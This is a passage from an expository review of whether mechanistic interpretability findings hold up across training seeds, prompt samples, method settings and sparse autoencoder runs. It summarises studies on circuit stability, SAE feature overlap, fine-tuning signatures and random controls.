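More fine-tuning runs would not show that the claim holds for transformers in general, because the runs all share an architecture, a dataset and usually a pretrained checkpoint. The MultiBERTs vary the pretraining seed, but only for one architecture. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, compares the problem to psychology, where researchers study a sample of people to learn about people in general. Nobody has worked out what a representative sample of language models would be, so it is often unclear which models a finding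 is meant to cover.

### Word importance in 2019

Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, trained text classifiers with ten seeds each and compared the explanations of their predictions. They used seven datasets, including film reviews, tweets and hospital notes. They scored the importance of each word in three ways, using attention weights, gradients and LIME. For each test text, they took the top 20% of words from each run and measured how much these lists overlapped.

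On average, 40 to 60% of the most important units differed between seeds. In one example, two sentiment classifiers gave the same correct answer with high confidence while attending to completely different words. LIME has random steps of its own, which could account for some of its variation. Attention weights and gradients depend only on the model and the text, so their variation came from retraining.

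The lists still overlapped more than two random selections of 20% of the words would, which would share only a fifth of their entries. Some words may also be interchangeable as evidence. If a review contains both "dreadful" and "boring", a classifier could use either word to reach the same answer.

As a remedy, Madhyastha and Jain proposed averaging the weights over all the updates so far and restarting each epoch from the average. In one comparison, this reduced the differences between attention patterns by about 60%. It cut the standard deviation of accuracy by 72% on average, although accuracy on one of the hospital datasets fell from 87.4% to 85.9%. More consistent explanations are not necessarily more accurate, because the averaging may simply lead every run to a similar model.

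A dispute about attention in the same year led to an early use of seed variance as a baseline. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace argued that attention weights are poor explanations, partly because they could construct very different weights that gave nearly the same predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that such a difference needs a baseline. They retrained the classifier with different seeds and measured how far the attention weights moved, which in current terms gave them a measured null. If the constructed weights are no further from the original than a retrained model's are, the distance alone is weak evidence against attention as an explanation.

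None of these figures transfers directly to transformers. Madhyastha and Jain used convolutional networks and LSTMs with a single attention layer close to the output, and Wiegreffe and Pinter also used LSTMs. Apart from pretrained word vectors, these networks learned their weights from scratch. A transformer has many attention heads in many layers, so there is no single list of attention weights to compare. Fine-tuning runs start from the same pretrained weights, which could make their explanations more alike, but a diverged run of BERT-large could make them less so.

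### A seed null for what fine-tuning changes

Researchers often explain fine-tuning by comparing a model's activations before and after it. With only one fine-tuned checkpoint, they can't separate the effect of the training from the luck of that run. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, measured both, mainly in Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. They trained it to call software functions and summarised each checkpoint as a graph:

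1. They ran 500 passages of general text through the model and recorded its activations at the last token, in layers 14 and 22.
2. A sparse autoencoder for each layer, trained on the base model, turned each activation vector into 50 active features out of 32,768.
3. For each pair of a layer-14 feature and a layer-22 feature, they multiplied the two activations and averaged the product over the passages, counting only the 2,000 largest products in each passage.
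4. They kept the 10,000 pairs with the highest averages as the edges of the graph.

If $E$ and $E'$ are the edge sets of two checkpoints, the distance between them is

$$D = 1-\frac{|E\cap E'|}{|E\cup E'|}$$

which is 0 for identical graphs and 1 for graphs with no edge in common. They used the same autoencoders for every checkpoint, so the autoencoders' own training seeds could not create differences between the graphs.

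The null for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on example answers, comes from four runs of one LoRA recipe, each with a different seed. Each seed was set before the model was created, so it controlled the adapter's starting values as well as the data order. The distances within the six pairs of runs show how far apart two runs of the same recipe normally are. A run counts as outside the null if it is further from the base model than any two of these four runs are from each other.

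Chen and colleagues built similar nulls for two other training methods, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and GRPO. DPO trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a prompt and favours those with above-average rewards.

| Training | Runs in the null | Distance between two runs | Distance from the base model | Runs outside the null |
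|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, Qwen, 29 updates | 4 | 0.0344–0.0381 | 0.0571–0.0615 | 5 of 5 |
| SFT, Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 0.0222–0.0257 | 0.0442–0.0452 | 4 of 4 |
| DPO, Qwen, 12 updates | 4 | 0.0298–0.0325 | 0.0317–0.0336 | 3 of 4 |
| DPO, Qwen, 29 updates | 4 | 0.0303–0.0334 | 0.0317–0.0356 | 1 of 4 |
| DPO, Qwen, 60 updates | 4 | 0.0294–0.0329 | 0.0317–0.0367 | 3 of 4 |
| GRPO, Qwen, 100–300 updates | 5 | 0.0354–0.0394 | 0.0338–0.0386 | 0 of 5 |

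The fifth SFT run on Qwen is an earlier one that they wanted to check against the null.

SFT clearly changed the graph, replacing about 300 of its 10,000 edges, while two SFT runs differed from each other by about 180. The result also held on Llama-3.1-8B, with a different family of autoencoders. But the 180-edge difference means that examining only one run can be misleading, because many of the individual changes in its graph would be different in another run.

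The DPO runs lie at the edge of their null distribution, and Chen and colleagues don't claim an effect for them. The GRPO runs lie inside their null distribution, even though GRPO raised accuracy on the function-calling task from 53% to about 89%. GRPO must have changed the model, so the change either doesn't show up in the graph or can't be distinguished from noise there.

The runs can have changes in common even when the result is inside the null. If each GRPO run had replaced an unrelated set of edges, two runs would be almost twice as far from each other as from the base model. Instead, the two distances are about equal, so the runs must have replaced many of the same edges. These may reflect a real effect of GRPO, or they may just be edges near the 10,000 cut-off, which any small disturbance can push in or out of the graph. Chen and colleagues treat the result as a failure to detect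 an effect, because this kind of test can't rule out a change that all the runs share.

### Why a borrowed null misleads

The distances in the table show that using one null for all three kinds of training could have led to wrong conclusions, although it would have taken less work. The two most distant DPO runs at 29 updates are 0.0334 apart, and every GRPO run is at least 0.0338 from the base model. All five GRPO runs would therefore have seemed to show an effect if judged against the DPO null, but none is outside GRPO's own null. Using the wrong null could also hide an effect. At 60 updates, three of the four DPO runs are outside their own null, but all four would be inside the SFT null.

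A null from another training recipe is the wrong comparison, because the spread between runs depends on the data, the learning rate, the number of updates and which weights the training changes. SFT on Qwen is so far outside both the SFT and GRPO nulls that the choice of null did not affect the conclusion, but researchers can't know this before they build the right null.

A same-recipe null can also leave out part of the variation. Chen and colleagues' DPO program used the same data order for every seed, so the null contained only the variation from the adapter's starting values and the hardware. When they repeated the 29-update experiment with shuffled data, the standard deviation of the distances between runs rose from 0.0012 to 0.0019, and no run was outside the null.

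Hardware caused a larger problem. Graphs of the same base model built on two types of GPU were 0.0367 apart, about as far apart as those of two SFT runs. In an earlier version of the study, some comparisons mixed GPU types, and the number of DPO runs outside the null rose from none to two to four as training got longer, which looked like an effect that grew with training. The researchers rebuilt the graphs on one type of GPU, got counts of three, one and three, and withdrew the claim.

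Comparing the fine-tuned model with its base is as important as repeating the training. In the GRPO model's graph, 1% of the active features received 42.9% of the total edge weight, but the figure for the base model was almost the same, at 42.7%. The expected figure if the weights were shuffled among the edges is 33%, so a researcher who looked only at the GRPO checkpoint might wrongly conclude that reinforcement learning concentrates activity in a few features.

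### How much four runs can establish

The original SFT run's similarity to the base model was 17.8 standard deviations below the average similarity between two runs. This would normally imply a minuscule p-value, but the six distances in the null come from only four runs and aren't independent. Chen and colleagues instead suppose that fine-tuning has no effect beyond ordinary variation, so that the base model is like one more run. Any of the $k+1$ models is then equally likely to be the odd one out, and the smallest p-value that $k$ runs can guarantee is

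$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

With four runs, the p-value can't be lower than 0.2, however large the effect is, and reaching 0.05 takes 19 runs. Chen and colleagues later trained 20 SFT runs, and all of them were outside the null. The supposition behind the p-value is artificial because every run starts from the base model, so Chen and colleagues put more weight on the size of the effect and its replication on Llama.

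Comparing two recipes takes fewer runs. After 29 updates, all four SFT runs were further from the base model than all four DPO runs. There are 70 ways to divide eight runs into two groups of four, and only two of them separate the runs completely, so the probability of complete separation by chance is 1 in 35. But the DPO runs used a tenth of the SFT learning rate, which might account for some of the gap, so the difference may not be due to SFT and DPO alone.

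Even a reproducible change in the graph may not be a change in how the model works. Chen and colleagues tested this by corrupting the layer-14 features that appeared only in the SFT graph. This affected the SFT model's output 12 times as much on average as corrupting random features that were active equally often. But if SFT had built a new mechanism out of these features, they should also have gained importance relative to the features found only in the base graph. They lost importance at two of the three graph sizes, and the test was inconclusive at the third. Chen and colleagues therefore claim only a reproducible change in which features are active together.

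### Explanations that a model writes itself

The reasoning that a reasoning model writes out before it answers is a good explanation of the answer only if the answer depends on it. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) tested for this dependence in Qwen3-8B, which had to decide whether an assistant should speak or stay silent at a given point in a group conversation.

Cutting off the reasoning halfway changed many of the decisions, but replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed even more, so much of the effect came from disrupting the model's usual format. To test whether the model relied on its reasoning, Mendi and Bent therefore compared the half-length reasoning with the filler. Keeping the first half moved the decisions back towards those the model made with its full reasoning. In the original model, this effect was modest but statistically reliable.

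Mendi and Bent then trained the model with GRPO, using either a reward for correct decisions or that reward plus a bonus when finishing the reasoning changed the decision. After training, the model's decisions still depended on its reasoning, but the size of this dependence varied between independent runs. When they repeated the accuracy-only training with three seeds, the variation between runs was larger than the difference between the two rewards. With one run of each, they could easily have reported that the bonus made the model's reasoning more faithful, or less faithful. Because a claim about a reward's effect is a claim about a training recipe, they count training runs rather than test items as the observations, as Xu and colleagues do.

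### What it means for two models to share a mechanism

The 2019 studies compared models word by word, and Chen and colleagues compared them edge by edge. These standards are strict, because two models might do the same thing in the same way with the relevant parts in different places. Trott proposes five ways a mechanism in one model can correspond to one in another.

| Type of correspondence | What the two models share |
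|---|---|
| Functional | Some component does the same job |
| Developmental | The component appears at a similar point in training |
| Positional | It is in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth |
| Relational | It interacts with other components in the same way |
| Configurational | It corresponds to a similar region or structure in the weights or activations |

Trott considers only functional correspondence strictly necessary. The other kinds of correspondence can make it more convincing that two mechanisms are the same, or show exactly how they differ. A head's number within its layer is uninformative across separately pretrained models, because the order of the heads is arbitrary. It is more informative across fine-tuning runs from one checkpoint, where head 5 of layer 3 starts with the same weights every time. It is then less surprising if the runs agree on a head's position,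 since they may have inherited it from pretraining.

Trott tried out two of the five on the PolyPythias, a set of small language models that van der Wal and colleagues pretrained with different seeds. He used nine seeds for each of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, and looked for heads that attend to the previous token. For a head $h$ and a text of $n$ tokens, let $A_h(i,j)$ be the attention from token $i$ to token $j$. The average attention to the previous token is

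$$R_h=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}A_h(i,i-1)$$

He computed this for every head at 16 points during pretraining and followed the highest value in each model.

The timing was very consistent. In all four sizes, strong previous-token attention appeared after about 1,000 updates, or two billion tokens of text. One smooth curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variance. The heads' positions varied more. In the smallest model the strongest heads were in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed, and there was little agreement between sizes. A claim that such heads form early in pretraining would therefore hold for other seeds of these models, though the heads might not be in layer 3.

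Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and reached higher values. Runs of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99 over training, compared with 0.95 for runs of different sizes. These correlations are less impressive than they sound, because any two curves that start low and rise at about the same time will be highly correlated. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the models' predictions. Previous-token attention is one of the simplest and most useful things a language model can learn, so more specialised mechanisms may be less consistent.

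### Directions that carry over to other models

A stronger test of correspondence is to apply a tool built on one model to another. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* with 11 instruction-tuned models from five families, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters. One of their tools was a refusal direction, which they found by subtracting a model's average activation on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones. Adding this direction to the activations makes the model refuse harmless requests.

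The coordinates of two models' activations don't match, so the direction can't simply be copied. Armstrong and colleagues ran the same prompts through both models and fitted a linear map from one set of activations to the other. They then moved the direction through the map and compared its effect with that of the direction built in the target model itself:

$$R=\frac{E_{\text{carried}}-E_0}{E_{\text{native}}-E_0}$$

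where $E_0$ is the result with no direction, or for answer scoring the model's ordinary accuracy. A value of 100% means that the carried direction works as well as the target's own. They tested all 110 ordered pairs of models, and did the same with a direction that scores answers to multiple-choice questions by how likely they are to be correct.

| Tool and test | Map fitted on ordinary questions | Map also fitted on prompts like the tool's |
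|---|---|---|
| Refusal direction, adding it to the activations | 54% | 102% |
| Correctness direction, ARC (science questions) | 16% | 88% |
| Correctness direction, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 77% | 98% |

For refusal, 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts were enough to reach the higher figure. Random directions recovered at most 1% of the steering effect, so the result isn't due to the models refusing whenever something disturbs their activations. A direction from the 1-billion-parameter Llama model also worked on the 70-billion-parameter one. A map fitted only on school mathematics prompts recovered just 2% of the effect, so the choice of prompts matters a lot. This may explain why some earlier attempts to transfer directions failed.

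This is good evidence that the tools correspond across a range of transformers, but it doesn't show what happens when one of them is retrained. The study used five seeds, which changed the prompts, the data splits and the random control directions, but it used the same released checkpoint of each model throughout. The 11 models differ in much more than a seed, which makes it unlikely that the refusal direction is an accident of a few runs. However, the averages leave out targets on which the model's own tool didn't work well enough, including Mistral-7B for refusal, so they can't show how often such a direction exists.

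The 110 pairs also provide less evidence than 110 independent pairs would, because each model appears in 20 of them. Armstrong and colleagues allow for this by resampling models instead of pairs, which makes their intervals two to three times wider.

### An explanation tested by changing the training data

Researchers can test an explanation of how training data led to a behaviour by retraining the model on altered data, and can repeat the test with several seeds. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, studied why language models assign a much lower probability to "donated the library the books" than to "donated the books to the library". One theory from linguistics is that hearing the second form repeatedly teaches speakers to avoid the first. A rival theory is that speakers become reluctant to use any very common verb in a new way.

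Guo and colleagues measured each sentence's surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to its words. The unusual form was more surprising for verbs that strongly prefer one form than for verbs that appear in both. This held in all 14 models they tested, which came from four families and ranged from 124 million to 70 billion parameters, so the pattern isn't specific to one checkpoint. For the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, the gap was 2.41 bits per word for verbs with the strongest preferences and 0.33 for verbs like "give" that appear freely in both forms.

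They then fine-tuned models on text in which they had changed how often the competing form appeared. The models' preferences shifted in the direction the theory predicts. Guo and colleagues replicated the experiment with five seeds and changed the frequencies in the opposite direction as a control. A prediction about the direction of a change is easier to reproduce than a list of important words or edges, because the size of the effect can vary a good deal between runs while its sign stays the same. The experiment measures behaviour, though, so five models that shift in the same way may use different components to do so.

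### Models with no siblings

Researchers can rarely test an explanation on other seeds of a large language model, because developers usually release only one training run. Trott responds to the objection that this makes generalisation too hard to study by arguing that the difficulty doesn't make the question less important, and that researchers can already use open models such as the Pythia suite and OLMo 2. Many studies also need only some of the released material. Comparing where a head is located, for instance, requires several finished models but no earlier checkpoints.

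The reply is a good defence of the research programme, but it doesn't make a finding from one large model any more general. The Pythia models that Trott compared across seeds have at most 410 million parameters, and even among these he found that timing changes with size. He also accepts that the available models are not a representative sample of possible ones, since developers build them for particular research or commercial purposes. If a model hasn't been retrained with other seeds, a researcher can still make a well-supported claim about that checkpoint and present anything broader as a hypothesis.

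Another objection is that automated tools will soon make it easy to analyse every new model from scratch, so researchers will not need to generalise. Trott answers that they would still need a way to describe how the explanations agree and differ. Automation would help test whether explanations survive retraining, because the same tool could examine twenty runs as easily as one, provided its own results were stable.

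Fine-tuning researchers have much less excuse for lacking siblings, because they can usually train some. Chen and colleagues' SFT recipe takes only 29 updates and trains 0.37% of the model's parameters. They estimate that their original set of experiments took about 35 GPU-hours, although this may not include the reinforcement learning. Siblings trained with this recipe would all start from the same pretrained weights, so they could support a claim about fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B with it, but not about what would happen if Qwen's developers had pretrained the model with another seed.

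## Whether the interpretability method gives the same answer twice

Chen and colleagues kept the autoencoders fixed and changed the checkpoint. The opposite experiment is to keep one checkpoint and repeat the interpretability method with a different seed, sample of texts or setting. If the explanation changes, retraining the model can't be the cause.

Some methods, such as computing gradients, involve no randomness. But the result of circuit discovery depends on which prompts the researcher uses, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) must itself be trained.

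### From single prompts to a circuit

Researchers estimate a published circuit from a limited sample of prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much this estimate varies in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version on three standard tasks. In Greater-Than, the model completes a sentence like "The siege lasted from 1732 to 17" and should choose a later year. In indirect object identification (IOI), it names the person in a short story who received something. In subject-verb agreement, it picks the singular or plural verb.

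The search starts by scoring each edge, a connection that carries one component's output to another. The researcher pairs a prompt $x$ with a corrupted version $x'$, for example one with a different year. She runs the model on $x$, then runs it again with one edge carrying the value it would have had on $x'$. The edge's score is the change in the output:

$$S_e(x,x') = Y\big(x, M_e(x')\big) - Y\big(x, M_e(x)\big)$$

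where $M_e$ is the value on edge $e$, and $Y$ measures the model's answer, for instance how much more probability it gives to later years than to earlier ones. For one pair of prompts this score is exact. But an edge can matter a lot for one sentence and little for another. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often about half its average.

Exact scores require two runs of the model for every edge and prompt. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so 100 prompts would need about 6.5 million runs. Researchers therefore use a fast approximation called edge attribution patching (EAP), which multiplies the change in the edge's value by the gradient of the output. EAP assumes that the output changes linearly with the edge's value. Suppose the output is instead the square of the edge's value, and the value goes from 1 to 3. The output rises by 8, but EAP multiplies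 the change of 2 by the gradient at 1, which is also 2, and gives $2 \times 2 = 4$. A variant called EAP-IG reduces this error by averaging the gradient at several points between the two values. With plain EAP, the standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts often exceeded the edge's average score.

The program then averages each edge's scores over the prompts. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean. An error of this size can change which edges the program includes in the circuit. Suppose the cut-off falls between two edges with true averages of 1.00 and 0.95. If their errors are independent, a sample of 100 prompts puts them in the wrong order 36% of the time, and the wrong edge gets into the circuit. A circuit is stable only if few edges have scores near the cut-off.

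### How much two circuits overlap

Méloux and colleagues compared circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Chen and colleagues measured the distance between graphs as one minus this index. If two circuits have ten edges each and share seven, they have 13 different edges in total, so the index is $7/13 = 0.54$. This is lower than the share of each circuit's edges that also appear in the other, which is 70%.

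Méloux and colleagues measured the effect of the sample by drawing 100 bootstrap resamples of each dataset and repeating the whole search on each. They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. The circuit error in the table is the share of prompts on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full model.

| What changed | Mean Jaccard index | Shared edges, if both circuits had ten | Mean circuit error |
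|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resample of the same prompts | 0.561 | 7.2 | 44% |
| Newly generated dataset | 0.790 | 8.8 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 8.9 | 15% |

These averages cover different combinations of model and task, because the researchers did not paraphrase the agreement prompts. For the five combinations with all three kinds of change, the means are about 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80, so the gap is even wider.

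Resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than new datasets did, which is odd. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts. But a new dataset also has sampling noise, which should be about as large if the datasets are the same size. The circuit errors also differ more than resampling alone would explain. For Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, the error was 66% with bootstrap resamples and 15% with new datasets. Some other difference between the experiments probably contributed, so the 0.561 is good evidence that circuits can be unstable but may not be a typical value.

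The average also covers a wide range. On Greater-Than, the instruction-tuned Llama had a mean index of only 0.33 under resampling. GPT-2 small had a perfect 1.00 on subject-verb agreement, but its circuit consisted of a single edge. Circuits were generally less stable in the Llama models than in GPT-2, which Méloux and colleagues take as a sign that reliable circuits are harder to find in more capable models. Three models from two families are too few to separate the effect of size from other differences.

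### Circuits under different settings

A researcher searching for circuits also has to choose how to approximate the scores, what to put in place of an edge's normal value, and whether to combine the scores by sum or median. Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of these choices on the same data. The first row below shows their reference, the median circuit, for the instruction-tuned Llama on Greater-Than. The number of shared edges can be calculated from the circuits' sizes and the index.

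| Setting | Edges | Shared with the reference | Jaccard index | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, average value as replacement, sum | 28 | 28 | 1.000 | 19% |
| EAP-IG, value from the corrupted prompt, sum | 16 | 16 | 0.571 | 20% |
| EAP-IG, value from the corrupted prompt, median | 10 | 3 | 0.086 | 20% |
| EAP, value from the corrupted prompt, sum | 23 | 15 | 0.417 | 20% |
| Gradients at the two end points only, otherwise as above | 16 | 13 | 0.419 | 20% |
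| EAP-IG applied to internal activations, otherwise as above | 17 | 4 | 0.098 | 20% |
| EAP-IG, average value at each position, sum | 33 | 14 | 0.298 | 41% |

The lowest index, 0.086, comes from changing both the replacement value and the way of combining the scores. A researcher who made these two choices differently would have published an almost entirely different circuit. On IOI, the lowest index was 0.071, where a circuit of six edges and one of nine shared a single edge. But the outputs of both circuits differed from the model's on about 70% of prompts or more, so neither circuit explained the model well.

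Two circuits can have a low index without contradicting each other. All 16 edges in the second row belong to the 28-edge reference circuit, but the index is only 0.571 because it penalises any difference in size. For the same reason, a ten-edge circuit could never score above 0.36 against the reference. Two random circuits of these sizes would almost never share an edge in a model with tens of thousands of edges, so even three shared edges are far more than chance would produce.

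Méloux and colleagues also varied all the choices together for GPT-2 small on Greater-Than, which produced 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, so the searches consistently excluded most of the model as unimportant for the task. Of those edges, 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits and only a handful in more than 80%. The most common edge, which runs from a late layer straight to the output, appeared in 91.5%.

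The index counts every edge equally, so it can't show whether the stable edges account for most of the circuit's behavior. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that weighting edges by importance might reveal a stable core among edges that vary. They tested only the EAP family of methods, on small models and three tasks with fairly clear rules, and computed exact scores only for GPT-2 small on two of those tasks. They argue that other methods face the same problem because those also have to average over prompts and pick a limited set of edges. This is a good reason to expect some instability there too, but it doesn't show how much.

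Some of the variation may also be legitimate. In another experiment, they corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the vectors that represent the tokens. The circuits changed with the strength of the noise, and their overlap varied most at a strength of around 0.2. But changing the strength also changes what the experiment measures, since the parts of a model that respond to a small disturbance may not be the ones that respond to a large one.

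### Sparse autoencoders with different seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured the effect of an SAE's seed by training pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the starting weights.

The order of the features in an SAE is arbitrary, so feature 5 in one might correspond to feature 9,000 in the other. Paulo and Belrose therefore needed a rule for matching them. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the reconstruction. They compared vectors by cosine similarity,

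$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The Hungarian algorithm then paired each feature with exactly one partner in the other SAE, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average similarity. Paulo and Belrose did this separately for encoders and decoders. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner both times and both similarities were at least 0.7.

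By this rule, two SAEs trained on a layer of Pythia-160M, with 32,768 features each, shared 42% of their features. SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features, shared 30%. The details of the rule made little difference to the Pythia result. Most similarities were either clearly high or clearly low, and taking each feature's nearest neighbour in the other SAE gave nearly the same share.

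Training SAEs with more seeds found more features, but with diminishing returns. In a set of nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict fairly accurately where the feature would be active. The feature paired with it in another SAE responded to short fragments of words, and the similarity between the two was only 0.10. A researcher who trained only that other SAE would have missed the country-name feature, so a feature's absence from an SAE is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the corresponding concept.

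The overlap also fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. It was higher for the basic SAE described at the start, which penalises the sum of its activations, than for the newer TopK SAE, which keeps the $k$ largest activations for each token and sets the rest to zero. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had reported that SAEs trained with different seeds shared more than 90% of their features, but those SAEs were smaller and of the basic kind.

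### Unstable features in a stable space

An average overlap can't tell a researcher whether to trust a particular feature. In June 2026, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated this for individual features by training 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one SAE, they counted in how many of the other 95 a feature with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7 appeared:

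$$\hat p_i=\frac{\text{number of other SAEs containing a match for feature } i}{95}$$

On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of features were stable, with a match in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, with a match in at most 5%. The 75% is much higher than the 30% and 42% that Paulo and Belrose found, but Gerasimov and colleagues used a smaller dictionary and a different model and layer, and they required only the decoders to match.

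To test whether the unstable features matter, the researchers switched some of them off and measured how well the SAE still reconstructed the activations. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so for a fair comparison they switched off four times as many unstable features. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, whereas switching off the smaller number of stable features made it much worse. GPT-2's next-word predictions followed a similar pattern. The two groups also tended to respond to different things. The word "substring" appeared in the automatic descriptions of 38.9% of the unstable features and 11.3% of the stable ones, while "phrase" appeared for 4.1% of the unstable features and 32.0% of the stable ones.

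Unstable features may also be different descriptions of the same part of the model. Suppose a model represents something in a three-dimensional space. One SAE describes the space with the directions

$$(1,0,0),\quad(0,1,0),\quad(0,0,1)$$

and another uses

$$\tfrac13(2,2,-1),\quad\tfrac13(2,-1,2),\quad\tfrac13(-1,2,2)$$

Each set consists of three perpendicular directions that together span the whole space. But the highest similarity between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is $2/3$, just below the 0.7 cut-off. Under the matching rule, the SAEs would share no features, although both sets span the same space.

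Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence that something like this happens in GPT-2. The decoder vectors of the unstable features effectively occupied about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones. Some overlap between seeds is inevitable, because even a random space with 60% of the dimensions would capture about 60% of a typical vector's squared length. Better evidence is that the main directions found with one seed described another seed's unstable features almost as well as that seed's own directions did. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features in one SAE also worked about as well on another.

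Gerasimov and colleagues then tested the idea on artificial data with known features. Of 100 features, 80 pointed in varied directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered nearly all of the 80 with every seed, but the features they found in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. So a crowded, low-dimensional region is enough to produce unstable features, though they note that this doesn't prove all unstable features in real models arise this way.

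The reinterpretation helps researchers who want to know which region of activation space a model uses more than those who want to label individual features. The claim that feature 8,112 detects a particular suffix, for instance, is about one direction, and another seed may divide the region differently.

### Making SAEs more consistent

Consistency depends partly on the kind of SAE. The table shows Gerasimov and colleagues' results for four kinds with similar numbers of active features per token. Explained variance measures how well the SAE reconstructs the activations.

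| Kind of SAE | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic (penalty on activations) | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK (trained for several values of $k$ at once) | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU (learns a threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

In this comparison, SAEs that reconstruct activations better tend to be less stable. Gerasimov and colleagues partly avoided this trade-off by training several SAEs, pooling their features, and starting a new SAE from the features most likely to reappear. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary TopK SAE. The drawback is that researchers have to train several SAEs to get one.

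In March 2026, Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, tried a cheaper remedy. They added a penalty on large weights to the training loss,

$$\lambda_w\big(\|W_{\text{enc}}\|^2+\|W_{\text{dec}}\|^2\big)$$

where $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the encoder and decoder matrices. Their training procedure already fixed the length of every decoder vector, so in practice the penalty acted only on the encoder. On TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M, trained with three seeds, it raised the proportion of shared features from under 2% to about 35%.

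These percentages count only the features still in use after training. In the SAE that Jedryszek and Crook examined most closely, the penalty cut the number in use from 16,384 to 1,699. The number of shared features therefore roughly doubled, from about 330 (2% of 16,384) to about 600 (35% of 1,699), and most of the improvement in the percentage came from discarding features that weren't shared. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty mainly makes the dictionary smaller. They had not yet compared the penalised SAE with an ordinary one of that size, but their suspicion is consistent with Paulo and Belrose's finding that smaller dictionaries overlap more.

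They also report that the remaining features were better for steering, which means adding a feature's decoder vector to the model's activations to change what it writes. The success rate rose from 6.3% without the penalty to 13.0% with it. But they could steer only with features that had a valid automatic description. All 300 sampled features had one without the penalty, compared with 185 of 300 with it. If the missing 115 counted as failures, the rate with the penalty would be 8.0%, and the difference from 6.3% could easily be chance.

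### One random control can mislead

Researchers often test a circuit by removing it and, as a control, removing the same number of randomly chosen components, a choice that depends on its own seed. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) looked for the attention heads behind induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern, such as predicting "B" after a second "A" when "A B" appeared earlier in the text. The control removed other heads from the same layers. In May 2026, Xu compared the original control, drawn with one seed, with eight more draws in each of three models.

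| Model | Accuracy with no heads removed | Original control | Mean of eight more controls | Range of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12% | 0.75–1.95% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73% | 3.85–15.60% |
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02% | 0.65–28.30% |

The original control was representative in OLMo 1B, but in Pythia 1B it was the most extreme of the nine draws. In that draw, removing random heads appeared to make the model nine times as accurate, which could have led a researcher to claim that those layers contain heads that suppress induction. Xu ran further tests on the heads involved and found no consistent mechanism behind the increase.

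A different seed could have led to the opposite mistake. Removing the 11 heads that Xu's screen picked out in Pythia 1B reduced accuracy to zero. Accuracy in the lowest random control was 0.65%, so with only that control, the chosen heads would have seemed hardly more important than random ones.

Xu considers one seed adequate when the control has a small effect and recommends at least five when the effect is large or in an unexpected direction. But one control with a small effect doesn't show that others would have small effects too. Excluding the highest and lowest, the new Pythia controls averaged 5.9% across the other six, fairly close to the original 4.05%. A researcher who drew one of those six might have stopped there. Extra controls need only more runs of the finished model and no training, so there is little reason to run only a few. The number of controls also limits how low the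 p-value can go, as the number of runs does in Chen and colleagues' null. With nine controls, the p-value can't be lower than 0.1.

### Explanations where there is nothing to explain

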